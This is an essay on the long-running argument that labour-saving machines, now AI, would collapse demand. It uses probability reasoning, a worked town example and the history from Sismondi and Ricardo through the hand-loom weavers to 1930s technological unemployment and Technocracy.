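# Weighing Stepwise Arguments About AI Against the Failed Predictions That Machines Would Destroy Demand

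## Stepwise arguments and the claim that machines destroy demand

Wages pay for much of what an economy sells, and labour-saving machines remove wages. Since the Swiss economist Sismondi in 1819, writers have argued from these two facts that mechanisation would eventually leave too few people with money to buy what the machines made. The fear returned in the 1930s and the 1960s, and artificial intelligence has now revived it. There has been no lasting collapse in demand, although many workers did lose their livelihoods to machines.

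According to the demand-collapse argument, labour-saving machines will cut wages so far that output cannot be sold and the economy contracts. This is a stepwise argument, meaning that it reaches its conclusion through a series of premises, each needed for the next. Stepwise arguments are often right, but the conclusion of this one has repeatedly failed to come true, even though each step looks reasonable and able people have made the argument. Explaining how that can happen requires a little logic and probability, and an account of where the money goes when a machine replaces a worker.

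### Valid arguments with doubtful premises

Logicians call a deductive argument valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. Validity concerns only form, so an argument with false premises can still be valid. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true, and only soundness guarantees a true conclusion.

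Almost any demand-collapse argument can be made valid with small changes, so the disputes are about premises. A false premise removes the argument's support for its conclusion, but it does not make the conclusion false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also points out. For example, a critic who found a false premise in a 1928 pamphlet about machines and ruin would not have shown that no depression was coming.

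Premises about an economy are rarely certainly true or certainly false, so it is useful to know how their uncertainty affects the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) sets out a theorem that Suppes proved in 1966. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises, where a statement's uncertainty is one minus its probability. If three premises each have an uncertainty of 1/11, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as 3/11. Adding a fourth such premise raises the limit to 4/11, even though the argument is still valid.

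If six premises are each 95% probable, the doubts add up to 30%, so the conclusion is at least 70% probable. If each is only 80% probable, the doubts add up to 120%, and the premises no longer guarantee the conclusion any minimum probability.

A chain of premises is also never more probable than its least probable premise, because the premises can't all be true unless that one is. If five premises are certain and the sixth has a 30% probability, the chain has a 30% probability. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), the American philosopher Charles Peirce advised philosophers against reasoning in a chain "no stronger than its weakest link". He preferred a cable of many slender fibres. A belief supported by six separate reasons still has five if one fails, whereas an argument that depends on six steps fails if any step does.

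### Multiplying the links

Usually a chain is a good deal weaker than its weakest link. For three premises the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

where "B given A" means the probability of B supposing that A is true. Longer chains add more terms of the same kind. Suppose a reader finds each of six steps 80% likely once the earlier ones are granted. After two steps the chain stands at 64%, after three at 51%, and after all six at 26%. At 95% per step the six come to 74%. So somebody who nods at every stage, with what feels like reasonable confidence, may be committed to thinking the whole chain improbable. The gap between 80% and 95% is also hard to feel from the inside, and it decides the matter.

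The word "given" is easy to overlook, but it matters because the steps in an economic argument tend to make one another more likely. If displaced workers find no new work, for example, total wages become much more likely to fall. Multiplying the stand-alone probabilities therefore gives too low a figure. This is one way to commit the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes an outcome look unlikely by splitting it into many stages and giving each too low a probability. The product also leaves out other routes to a collapse in demand, such as a banking panic with no machine involved, so the probability of a collapse is higher than the probability of a collapse by these six steps.

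### Why a longer story persuades

Each added step can only lower the probability of the whole argument, yet longer arguments often feel stronger. The best-known evidence comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave students a sketch of an invented woman called Linda. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

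Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement cannot be more probable than the shorter one. Yet 89% of students without statistical training ranked it higher, as did 90% of a group who had taken some statistics and 85% of doctoral students in decision science. Rating a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman then tried to make the error hard to commit. They showed 142 undergraduates only the two critical statements, and 85% still chose the longer one. When they asked which statement students would bet on to win $10, the figure fell to 56%. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated each statement on a scale, 36% made the error. They argued that people judge how well a description fits Linda and report that as its probability. Adding that she is a feminist makes the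 description fit her better, even though the longer description covers fewer possibilities.

Their forecasting experiments are closer to arguments about machines. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average answers (geometric means) were 0.14% and 0.47%, so participants rated the story with the extra event more than three times as likely. Each participant saw only one version, just as readers of a scenario normally see the full story without the bare outcome beside it.

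In a smaller experiment in the same paper, students heard about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was instead a different person, Mr G., the error rate fell to 29%. This suggests that much of the error came from the connection between age and heart attacks, and a stepwise argument consists almost entirely of such connections.

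Researchers disagree about how far to trust these findings. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the two-statement test in California. They found that 58% of students working alone and unpaid made the error. Offering $4 for the right answer reduced this to 33%, and letting paid students discuss the question in groups of three reduced it to 10%. They concluded that the fallacy is not a serious concern for economics. Payment alone probably helps less than their results suggest. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 3,276 people, found that it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.4.

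Other critics blame the wording, arguing that people use "and" more loosely than logicians do. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* with 1,032 people, each of whom saw one version of the question. The average estimates were that about 10 of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers and about 19 are bank tellers and feminists. A stricter wording made no difference. But a similar description of James, a bohemian college drop-out, did not lead to higher estimates for the combined category.

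How often people commit the fallacy depends on the material, and effort can reduce it. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) found that adults who thought aloud made fewer such errors when judging people, but not when judging draws of poker chips. In another health-survey question, Tversky and Kahneman cut the error rate from 65% to 31% just by asking respondents to estimate the second component before the combination. These results are a fair reason to write an argument as a numbered list and examine the items one at a time.

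### The six links

Written out in this way, the demand-collapse argument has six links:

1. Machines do the work for less.
2. Displaced workers find no comparable work.
3. Total wages fall.
4. Owners neither spend nor invest the gain.
5. Lower prices do not make up for lost wages.
6. Policy does not restore spending.

To follow the money, imagine a town with one employer and 100 workers, each paid $10 a week, or $1,000 in total. Each week they make 1,200 baskets of goods, which sell for $1 each, and the owner keeps the remaining $200 as profit. The workers and the owner spend all their income on baskets, so the $1,200 paid out in wages and profit comes back as sales.

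Now the owner installs a machine that makes 600 baskets a week. (Its cost is left out to keep the sums short.) Fifty workers lose their jobs. Output stays at 1,200 baskets, the wage bill drops to $500, and the owner expects a profit of $700. No money has left the town. The $500 that used to go to fifty workers now stays with the owner, and the rest of the argument is about what happens to it.

Suppose the owner uses it to hire the same fifty people, at their old pay, to build a house. Total wages return to $1,000, the workers buy as many baskets as before, and total spending rises to $1,700 because the town now pays for a house as well. The argument therefore holds only if the fifty find no comparable work and the remaining fifty gain little from their higher productivity, since a raise to $20 each would bring total wages back to $1,000 with nobody rehired. Without rehiring or raises, total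 wages fall to $500.

Even then demand has not fallen, because the owner can buy $700 worth of baskets, and all 1,200 sell. Spending drops only if the owner keeps buying $200 worth and locks the other $500 in a strongbox. Total spending is then $700, so 500 of the 1,200 baskets go unsold. The next week the business takes in $700 and pays $500 in wages, which leaves the owner with $200 again. Making 700 baskets requires only the machine and nine workers, so the business lays off 41 more people. Their $410 in wages disappears from the following week's sales, and demand spirals downward as the argument predicts.

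Lower prices could stop the collapse. At about 58 cents a basket, $700 buys all 1,200 baskets, and the fifty people still in work can afford 857 instead of the 500 they used to buy. The collapse happens only if prices don't fall enough. A government could also stop it by taxing the idle $500 and paying it to the dismissed workers, which would bring spending back to $1,200 at the old price.

The example also shows that the six links are not independent. An owner who spends the gain on hiring people breaks both the link about work and the link about hoarding.

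### Say's law, general gluts and compensation

The oldest general objection to the argument is Say's law, named after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say. It holds that producing goods generates the income to buy them, so a lasting general glut is impossible. A general glut is an excess of supply over demand across all goods at once, and the Great Depression is the usual example. In the town, the price of every basket becomes somebody's wage or profit. Followers of Say add that banks lend out savings and borrowers spend them. On their view, if baskets pile up, the town has made too many baskets and too little of something else. Economists have disputed Say's law since the 1810s, and the demand-collapse argument works only if the law fails for long enough to matter when the owner hoards.

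Compensation mechanisms are processes that can offset the loss of jobs to machines. Cheaper goods sell in larger quantities, so more workers are needed to make them. Workers are also needed to build the machines, owners invest their profits, and new products create new kinds of work. Each mechanism can fall short. A monopolist may keep prices up, machine-makers mechanise too, pessimistic firms delay investment, and a new product may simply replace an old one. Vivarelli (2007) surveyed the theory and evidence in *Innovation and Employment* and concluded that compensation always operates but can't be assumed in advance to make up for all the lost jobs. If that is right, no general law settles the question for either side, and each wave of machines must be examined separately.

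### Collapse and harm are different conclusions

The town example leads to two predictions that people often confuse. One is a collapse of total demand, and the other is distributional harm, in which workers, or some groups of them, lose income while total output and spending hold up.

| After the machine arrives | Total weekly spending | Baskets sold | Weekly income of each dismissed worker |
|---|---|---|---|
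| Owner hires the fifty to build a house | $1,700 | 1,200 | $10 |
| Owner spends the gain on baskets | $1,200 | 1,200 | $0 |
| Owner hoards, prices fall to 58 cents | $700 | 1,200 | $0 |
| Owner hoards, government taxes and pays out $500 | $1,200 | 1,200 | $10 |
| Owner hoards, prices and policy do not move | $700, then less | 700, then fewer | $0 |

Only the last row shows a collapse. In the rows where the owner buys the extra baskets or prices fall, the town sells everything it makes, though for fewer dollars when prices fall. In both cases, fifty people still have nothing to live on.

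Workers are harmed if the machine is cheaper and the people it displaces find no comparable work. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that both hold is 64%, compared with 26% for all six steps needed for a collapse in demand. A history in which total spending always recovered is therefore good evidence against the collapse but very poor evidence that the displaced workers were all right. Similarly, a ruined trade, however well documented, does not show that the economy as a whole was running out of customers.

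## Gluts, machinery and hand-loom weavers, 1817 to 1848

Britain went through two trade slumps in the five years after the Napoleonic Wars, in 1815 and 1818–19. The Marxist economist Rosa Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), traced economists' first serious doubts about capitalism to these crises. The slumps seemed to have temporary causes, since Napoleon's blockade had cut English manufacturers off from the Continent and let rival industries grow up there, and the war had left Continental customers exhausted.

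Sismondi, who had earlier taught Adam Smith's economics, thought the problem was more fundamental. His *Nouveaux principes d'économie politique* (1819) set out the first full version of the demand-collapse argument. Within about a year, the English economist Thomas Malthus had published his own version, and Jean-Baptiste Say and the followers of David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the day, had attacked both.

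### Sismondi and the king with the crank

Sismondi started from the premise that a nation's output sells only if people have the income to buy it. But no manufacturer checks the national income before expanding. Each sees that he can take customers from his rivals by charging less, so he buys machinery and cuts wages. Total output therefore grows while workers have less income to buy it.

Sismondi argued that the home market for factory goods narrows as wealth concentrates, even though the owner now has the money the workers lost, because rich and poor people buy different things. Workers spend their wages on the plain food and cloth that farms and factories produce in bulk. A man with a hundred times their income buys luxuries, many of them foreign or handmade, rather than a hundred times as many shirts. Manufacturers therefore have to look for buyers abroad.

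He didn't expect lower prices to fill the gap either. His example was the stocking frame, a knitting machine that saved nearly 99% of the labour of knitting by needle but made stockings barely 10% cheaper, because much of the saving went on buildings, machines and materials. He also doubted that producers would leave an overstocked trade. A weaver who knows only weaving responds to lower pay by working longer hours, and a factory owner who can't recover the money he spent on machines keeps them running, so both add to the unsold goods.

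Sismondi thought an invention did good when demand already exceeded what people could make, and harm when it did not. He did not want to ban machines. In a passage that Hobson quotes in *Functional socialism*, Sismondi blamed "the unjust distribution of the goods produced" and not the machinery itself.

Sismondi's best-known image comes from an attack on Ricardo. Ricardo had written that a man with £20,000 of capital and £2,000 of yearly profit need not care whether he employed a hundred men or a thousand, and that a nation was much the same as long as its rents and profits held up. Sismondi answered that in that case England could wish for nothing better than a king alone on the island, turning a crank while automata did all the work.

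The king would turn the crank only as much as he liked, so there would be no glut. Because he is alone on the island, the image makes a strong point about who gets the output, but it gives no reason to think that the output would go unsold.

### Malthus and too much saving

Malthus, already famous for his essay on population, reached the same conclusion by a different route in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1820). Machines were not his main worry. He thought they usually did good as long as cheaper goods found a wider market, and he cited cotton, where this had happened on a huge scale.

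Malthus worried about thrift. If landlords and capitalists gave up servants and comforts and put the money into production, output would rise, but the people best able to buy it would have just decided to consume less. Workers couldn't make up the difference, because if their wages bought the entire output, their employers would make no profit. Prices would fall, profits would vanish and employers would stop hiring. Malthus therefore saw a use for "unproductive consumers", such as landlords, servants and officials, who buy goods without adding to the supply. He also favoured public works for the post-war unemployed.

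Malthus did not believe that savers hoarded their money, and wrote that no economist of his time could mean hoarding by saving. Suppose the owner of the town's basket machine puts the spare $500 into building a second machine. The builders receive the $500 and spend it on baskets, so demand holds up for now. A shortage of buyers could appear only later, when the second machine starts producing baskets. By then the owner can see that baskets are selling badly and invest in something else. For his argument to work, Malthus needed to explain why owners would keep investing in the wrong things everywhere at once, and he never did so convincingly.

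### The replies, and Mill's concession

Say answered in his *Letters to Mr. Malthus* (1820) by restating his law that people pay for products with other products, using money only as a medium of exchange. An early English preface to the letters, republished by the free-market think tank FEE (2018), applies this law to Malthus's remedy, arguing that unproductive consumers "can only consume by means of what others produce". On this view, taxing a manufacturer to pay an official who then buys the manufacturer's cloth does not add to demand.

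Say admitted that machines could throw people out of work for a time, and suggested employing them on roads and canals. He was less flexible about his theory. In later exchanges he came close to defining a product as something that sells for at least its cost. By that definition there can never be a general excess of products, even when merchants' warehouses are full of goods they can't sell at cost.

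Ricardo answered more directly, complaining in notes on Malthus's book that Malthus forgot that to save is to spend. A capitalist uses the money he saves to pay workers, who spend it on food and clothes.

Ricardo's follower J. R. McCulloch attacked Sismondi anonymously in the *Edinburgh Review* in October 1819. Sismondi replied in 1820 with the example of the Leipzig book fair, where booksellers swapped their stocks. As Luxemburg quotes him, demand in the proper sense has not begun at that point, because no reader has bought anything. She found the example crude, and it is, but it shows that goods can change hands without reaching anyone who wants them and can pay, a point Say's followers tended to skip.

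John Stuart Mill, who accepted Say's law, stated the difficulty better. In an essay written around 1830 and published in 1844, he agreed that under barter nobody can sell without buying, but money separates the two acts. Someone who sells today can keep the money for a month or a year, and in a panic almost everyone wants to do so at once. For a while there can then be too much of every commodity except money. Mill returned to the point in 1848 and said that Sismondi had misread it. He wrote that a crisis came from a contraction of credit, and that the cure was to restore confidence, not to produce less.

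Mill, a defender of Say's law, conceded that owners might hoard their money, as the owner with the strongbox does in the town example, though he thought this would not last long. Neither Sismondi nor Malthus based his case on hoarding. In Sismondi's account owners spend on the wrong goods, and in Malthus's they invest too eagerly.

| Link | Sismondi | Malthus | Say, and Ricardo before 1821 | Mill |
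|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines do the work for less | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 2. Displaced workers find no comparable work | Accepted, unless demand had grown first | Accepted where the market could not widen | Denied, except for a time | Accepted for some trades |
| 3. Total wages fall | Accepted | Not part of his case | Denied | Possible but rare |
| 4. Owners neither spend nor invest the gain | Owners spend, but on the wrong goods | Owners invest too much and consume too little | Denied | Accepted for the length of a crisis |
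| 5. Lower prices do not make up for lost wages | Accepted | Depends on the product | Denied | Denied, outside a crisis |
| 6. Policy does not restore spending | Wanted employers to support their idle workers | Wanted public works | Say favoured public works, Ricardo did not | Trusted to returning confidence |

### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he wrote that his opinions had undergone "a considerable change". He still held that machines benefited landlords and capitalists, but he now thought that replacing workers with machines was often very harmful to the workers.

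His old argument was that workers displaced by machines would find other work. Suppose a machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many. Some stocking-makers lose their jobs. But the capital that used to pay them still exists, and its owner will want to earn a profit on it, so he will hire them to make something else.

He now said that his mistake was to assume that gross income rises whenever net income does. By net income he meant what landlords and capitalists receive, while gross income also includes what supports the workers. A machine can leave the owner's income unchanged while shrinking the total.

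To show this, he imagined a capitalist who both farms and manufactures necessities, with the same £20,000 of capital and £2,000 of profit that had provoked Sismondi. Buildings and tools make up £7,000 of the capital. The other £13,000 is a stock of food and necessities that supports the workers for a year. In a normal year the workers produce £15,000 worth of these goods. The capitalist consumes £2,000 worth and has £13,000 left to pay the workers for the next year.

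The next year he has half the men build a machine while the other half make food and necessities. He pays all the men their usual wages, £13,000 in total. At the end of the year the machine is worth £7,500, and the food and necessities are worth another £7,500. The capitalist is as rich as ever, since his buildings, his machine and his goods add up to £22,000, which is £20,000 of capital and £2,000 of profit. But only the food and necessities can support workers, and once he has consumed his £2,000, £5,500 of them remains.

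| | Normal year | Machine under construction | Machine in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Consumed by the capitalist | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left to pay workers next year | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

Ricardo gave no headcount, but if each man costs £25 a year, employment falls from 520 to 220. The 220 men and the machine then produce £7,500 a year, enough to cover their wages for another year and the capitalist's £2,000 profit. The capitalist therefore has no reason to mind that the total product has halved. In *Theories of Surplus Value*, Marx admired Ricardo's bluntness and wrote that capitalist production has met its aim as long as the surplus grows, even if the total product shrinks.

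Ricardo's example contains no glut. In the last column, the workers buy £5,500 of goods and the capitalist takes £2,000, which accounts for all £7,500. Ricardo had kept Say's law and given up only his earlier conclusions about work and wages. Total output does fall, which makes this a harsher case than ordinary distributional harm. But it falls because half the men spent a year building a machine instead of growing food, and the workers bear the whole loss.

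Another of his examples fits distributional harm exactly. A farmer who employs 100 men finds that he would earn more by giving the food that now feeds 50 of them to horses. He makes the switch, and his output may even rise. But unless his extra income is enough to employ the men as well as the horses, the men are worse off.

The harm in Ricardo's account need not last. Cheaper goods let the capitalist live as well as before on less money, so he can save more, and the added capital creates more jobs. Ricardo expected these savings to "soon" exceed the original loss. His example moved existing capital out of wages all at once, but he noted that real inventions spread gradually and are mostly funded by new savings. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and create no jobs in England.

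The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell disputed Ricardo's example in 1901. He argued that the dismissed men would compete for jobs and push wages down until hand methods became profitable again, so total output need not fall. That may keep output up, but it does so by lowering wages, which was the harm Ricardo had in mind. Mill took up the same problem in the chapter on circulating and fixed capital in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He agreed that workers lose when fixed capital grows at the expense of the fund for wages, but doubted that this often happened to the working class as a whole. He also said that legislators had a duty to look after the particular people who lost.

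Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that Ricardo changed his mind in response to events in the cotton districts. He had rejected a similar theoretical case from the economist John Barton in 1817, so theory alone seems not to have moved him. In 1819 he entered Parliament and sat on a committee on the Poor Laws, where he saw plenty of evidence that workers could not live on their wages. That August, troops broke up a reform meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Discontent among hand-loom weavers was part of the background.

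This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Acemoglu and Johnson call it "likely" and admit that nobody has identified the moment when Ricardo changed his mind. A brief from the MIT Stone Center (2026) states without qualification that he did so after seeing the collapse of weavers' wages at first hand. Ricardo's chapter mentions a cotton manufacturer once, in passing, and never mentions the weavers.

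### What happened to the weavers

Spinning machines at first helped the weavers. Early in the eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours of work. With the powered machines of about 1795, it took 300. Weavers still turned the yarn into cloth on hand looms, mostly at home, and many former spinners took up weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson think this experience explains Ricardo's early optimism, and it is a good example of a compensation mechanism.

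Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that weavers earned about as much as building labourers in the early 1790s and then earned more than them for some twenty years. He argues that these high earnings helped bring about their own end. William Horrocks's power loom of 1803 averaged about 35 passes of the shuttle a minute over the working day, against 65 for a good hand weaver. It could compete only because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, hired women at lower pay, and used a new machine to prepare the yarn. If hand weavers had earned less, inventors would have needed a much better loom before anyone bought it. So the first of the six links, that machines do the work for less, depended partly on how much the weavers earned.

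Hand-loom weavers' earnings then collapsed. In the series that Acemoglu and Johnson use, their average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Factory workers' pay barely moved between 1806 and 1820, from 121 to 124 pence. A family of six near Colne in Lancashire could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 25 in 1819 and 12 in 1833. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's pay would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers petitioning for help had a motive to exaggerate, but people with no sympathy for them gave similar accounts.

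| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | 168,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 274,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 366,000 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 208,000 | 421,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 | 394,000 |
| 1847 | 53,000 | 277,000 | 330,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | 455,000 |

Most of the fall in hand-loom weavers' pay had happened by 1820, when Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 hand-loom weavers, or 17 weavers for every machine. Crowding and bad trade probably did more of this early damage than machines did. Between 1806 and 1820 the number of weavers rose by almost a third, in a trade that was easy to learn and cheap to enter, and slumps after the war reduced demand for cloth. Allen, however, places the collapse in the 1820s, when better looms were spreading, and from then on the machine's role is hard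 to doubt. By 1833 there were about 100,000 power looms. If Ricardo was reacting to the weavers' distress in 1821, the power loom had only begun to cause it.

Sismondi had predicted that producers would not leave an overstocked trade, and he was right about the weavers. Contemporaries thought the weavers had worked four days a week in the good years and 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, by the 1830s. Some refused to give up their independence for factory discipline, and many had nowhere to go because the cotton factories did not expand quickly until the 1820s and preferred to hire women and children, so the trade shrank slowly. Even when total employment in cotton recovered, many of the new jobs went to other people.

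### Engels' pause

To judge what happened to workers beyond the weaving trade, historians compare output per worker with the real wage, which is pay adjusted for the cost of living. Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. He named the long wage stagnation after Friedrich Engels, who described the English working class in 1845, just as the stagnation was ending.

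Allen's explanation resembles Ricardo's account of recovery, although the recovery Ricardo expected "soon" took a working lifetime or more. New technology raised the demand for capital, and the profit rate roughly doubled, from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Most workers could save nothing, so capitalists and landlords did the saving, and capitalists put aside about a fifth of their income. In Allen's model, machines and workers are poor substitutes for each other across the economy as a whole, so new technology raises output very little until capital catches up. Capital caught up around the middle of the century, and wages then began to rise with productivity.

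Other historians dispute nearly all of these figures. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) recalculates the rise in output per worker by Allen's own method and gets 39%, not 46%. The 12% for wages comes from an index by the historian Charles Feinstein, and using Allen's own cost-of-living figures would make it 18%. Humphries and Weisdorf put the rise in real wages much higher, at 35%, and Gregory Clark puts it at 46.5%. If Clark is right, wages rose faster than output per worker and there was no pause.

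Part of this dispute is about the price of bread. Clark inferred it from the price of wheat because he suspected that the quality of loaves had changed. Allen used recorded prices for a loaf whose quality was fixed by law. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, and the recorded prices look like better evidence of what families paid. The weavers' losses are severe on either index.

Crafts has another objection, which does not depend on Clark. The real wage compares pay with the prices of what workers buy, but calculating labour's share of national income requires comparing pay with the prices of what the country produces. Britain produced a lot of cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper, while its workers spent most of their money on food. Measured this way, labour's share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen's estimate falls to 44.4%. Profits still gained in Crafts's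 figures, but at the expense of landlords. He also notes that population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. Growth that fast would once have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise was a good result by earlier standards.

The evidence for the pause is therefore weaker than its frequent mention in debates about AI suggests. Slow growth in living standards before the 1830s is well supported on the price series that Acemoglu and Johnson prefer, but a large shift of income from workers to capitalists is not.

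### Where the argument broke

None of these estimates shows demand collapsing. Crafts finds that real earnings per worker rose by 11.6% between 1770 and 1820, while the population grew by about three quarters. Unless the share of people in work changed much, the country's total real wages nearly doubled. So the third link failed for the nation, though it held in hand-loom weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson, who are pessimistic about this period, find no mass unemployment either.

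The fourth link failed too. Owners spent most of their profits and invested much of the rest. Investment rose from about 6% of national output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. Allen calculates saving from investment, so his figures could miss hoarding in a bad year. Mill's account also fits the slumps of the period well. But over the decades the money went into building mills, houses and eventually railways.

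Sismondi was partly right on one point. Cotton rose from 6% of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42% in 1814–16, so the industry did depend heavily on foreign buyers, as he said it would. But those buyers did not run out, and Britain used their payments to buy imports, including raw cotton for the mills.

Even so, several hundred thousand weavers and their families lost most of their income, and many found nothing comparable. Those who moved into factories gave up control over their hours and worked under close supervision. Slides that the Bank of England published in 2018 conclude that the real problem was the quality of employment, not the quantity. They give life expectancy at birth in large towns as 32.5 years in the 1810s and 33 in the 1860s, while in the countryside it rose from 43.3 to 46.5. Bad housing and sewers account for much of that gap, so machinery was at most an indirect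 cause.

Karl Marx built on Ricardo's chapter and on the weavers' history. In *Capital* (1867) he argued that machinery keeps creating a "reserve army" of unemployed workers, whose competition for jobs holds down everyone else's pay. This is a claim about work and wages, the second and third links. It does not need a lasting glut, because Marx's capitalists reinvest their profits. He expected crises of overproduction to recur, as he and Engels had written in the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), but he thought the system would recover after each one. By the time *Capital* appeared, British real wages had been rising for more than twenty years.

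## The Great Depression and technological unemployment

The fear of machines faded as living standards rose. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) describes how economists outside the Marxist tradition largely dropped the subject in the late nineteenth century. Americans took it up again in the late 1920s, during a boom. Within a few years, about a quarter of the country's workers were unemployed and factories stood idle for lack of customers. Demand really had collapsed, and many people blamed machines.

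### The alarm before the crash

In 1927, when US unemployment was 3.9%, Secretary of Labor James Davis, a former ironworker, gave a speech about machines replacing workers. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) reprints it at length. Davis said that a worker using one type of bottle machine made 41 times as many bottles as by hand. He expected new industries to absorb the displaced glass blowers eventually, as they always had. But inventors now seemed to be producing labour-saving machines faster than they produced new industries, and he asked whether the result would be "a permanent jobless class".

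New statistics made the question look urgent. Katselidis, Vouldis and Michaelides (2010), in *Sumner Slichter and Emil Lederer*, trace the debate to productivity studies published between May and July 1927, which showed that output per worker was rising in some industries while employment fell. *Unemployment in the United States*, the record of congressional hearings held around 1930, reports that total production rose by 35% and employment by 38% between 1909 and 1919. Between 1919 and 1929, production rose by 42%, but plants employed 585,000 fewer people.

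The economist Sumner Slichter probably coined the term "technological unemployment", meaning unemployment caused by labour-saving technology, in a *New Republic* article of February 1928. According to *What is Technological Unemployment?* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025), Slichter saw two main causes of unemployment, the business cycle and technical progress, and thought business cycles had come under better control, so the technological kind would be "with us permanently". Twenty months after his article, the stock market crashed, and the worst slump in American history followed.

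Slichter had used figures for factories and railways, which were only part of the economy. The Marxist writer Lewis Corey calculated in 1934 that manufacturing, coal mining and the railways together employed about a million fewer workers in 1929 than in 1920. But Field's *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) puts national unemployment in 1929 at only 3.2%, so other industries must have taken on roughly as many people as these three lost. In Corey's table, manufacturing lost 163,000 jobs to efficiency and about two million to lower output in the slump of 1921.

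Other economists, including Paul Douglas and Gottfried Haberler, defended Say's law. A critic quoted in the congressional hearings argued that companies "promptly spent" their savings on new plants and machines, and that banks lent out the rest. This argument denied the fourth link, that owners neither spend nor invest the gain. It was a fair description of the 1920s but would soon be very inaccurate for the 1930s.

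### Keynes's temporary phase

The British economist John Maynard Keynes took up Slichter's term in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay based on talks he gave in 1928. He wrote that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they were finding new uses for it, but he called this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment".

He meant that new uses for labour would catch up, though he did not say when. He expected living standards in progressive countries to rise between fourfold and eightfold over the next hundred years. People whose basic needs were met would then choose to share out the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week. Küsters and Schneider point out that later writers often confuse the essay's account of unemployment in 1930, which was a problem of adjustment, with its forecast of a short working week, which was a benefit of being rich.

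Keynes also blamed the banking and monetary system, which he said was preventing interest rates from falling fast enough. He estimated the waste from these problems at no more than 7.5% of national income, but actual losses soon exceeded that. Jespersen (2023) describes Keynes as "mid-stream" in the essay because he still thought of savings as the source of investment. Keynes had identified both a monetary and a technological cause, but he did not yet have a theory for working out how much each mattered.

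### Technocracy and the federal studies

Technocracy, a more extreme version of the argument, became a craze in 1932. It was a movement of engineers and architects, based at Columbia University and led by Howard Scott. A 1932 report in Time's *Science* section describes their plan to chart output, energy use and employment for 3,000 commodities. Scott held that the price system was a relic of an age when people did the work with their muscles. The Technocrats wanted engineers to run the economy and to replace money with units of energy. According to Time, everyone would work about 12½ hours a week for 20 years and receive the same large income. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* estimates that technocracy clubs had as many as 250,000 members in early 1933.

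The movement broke up almost as quickly as it had grown. Jones (2003), in *Denouement*, recounts that the editor of the trade magazine *Iron Age* checked Scott's figures. Scott had claimed that productivity per worker in the iron industry had risen 650-fold, but the true figure over fifty years was 23-fold. He had also claimed that a flour worker produced 30,000 barrels a day, when the real number was 500. Reporters discovered that Scott, who some colleagues believed had a German doctorate, had run a small floor-polish business. His committee split after he gave an incoherent radio address in January 1933.

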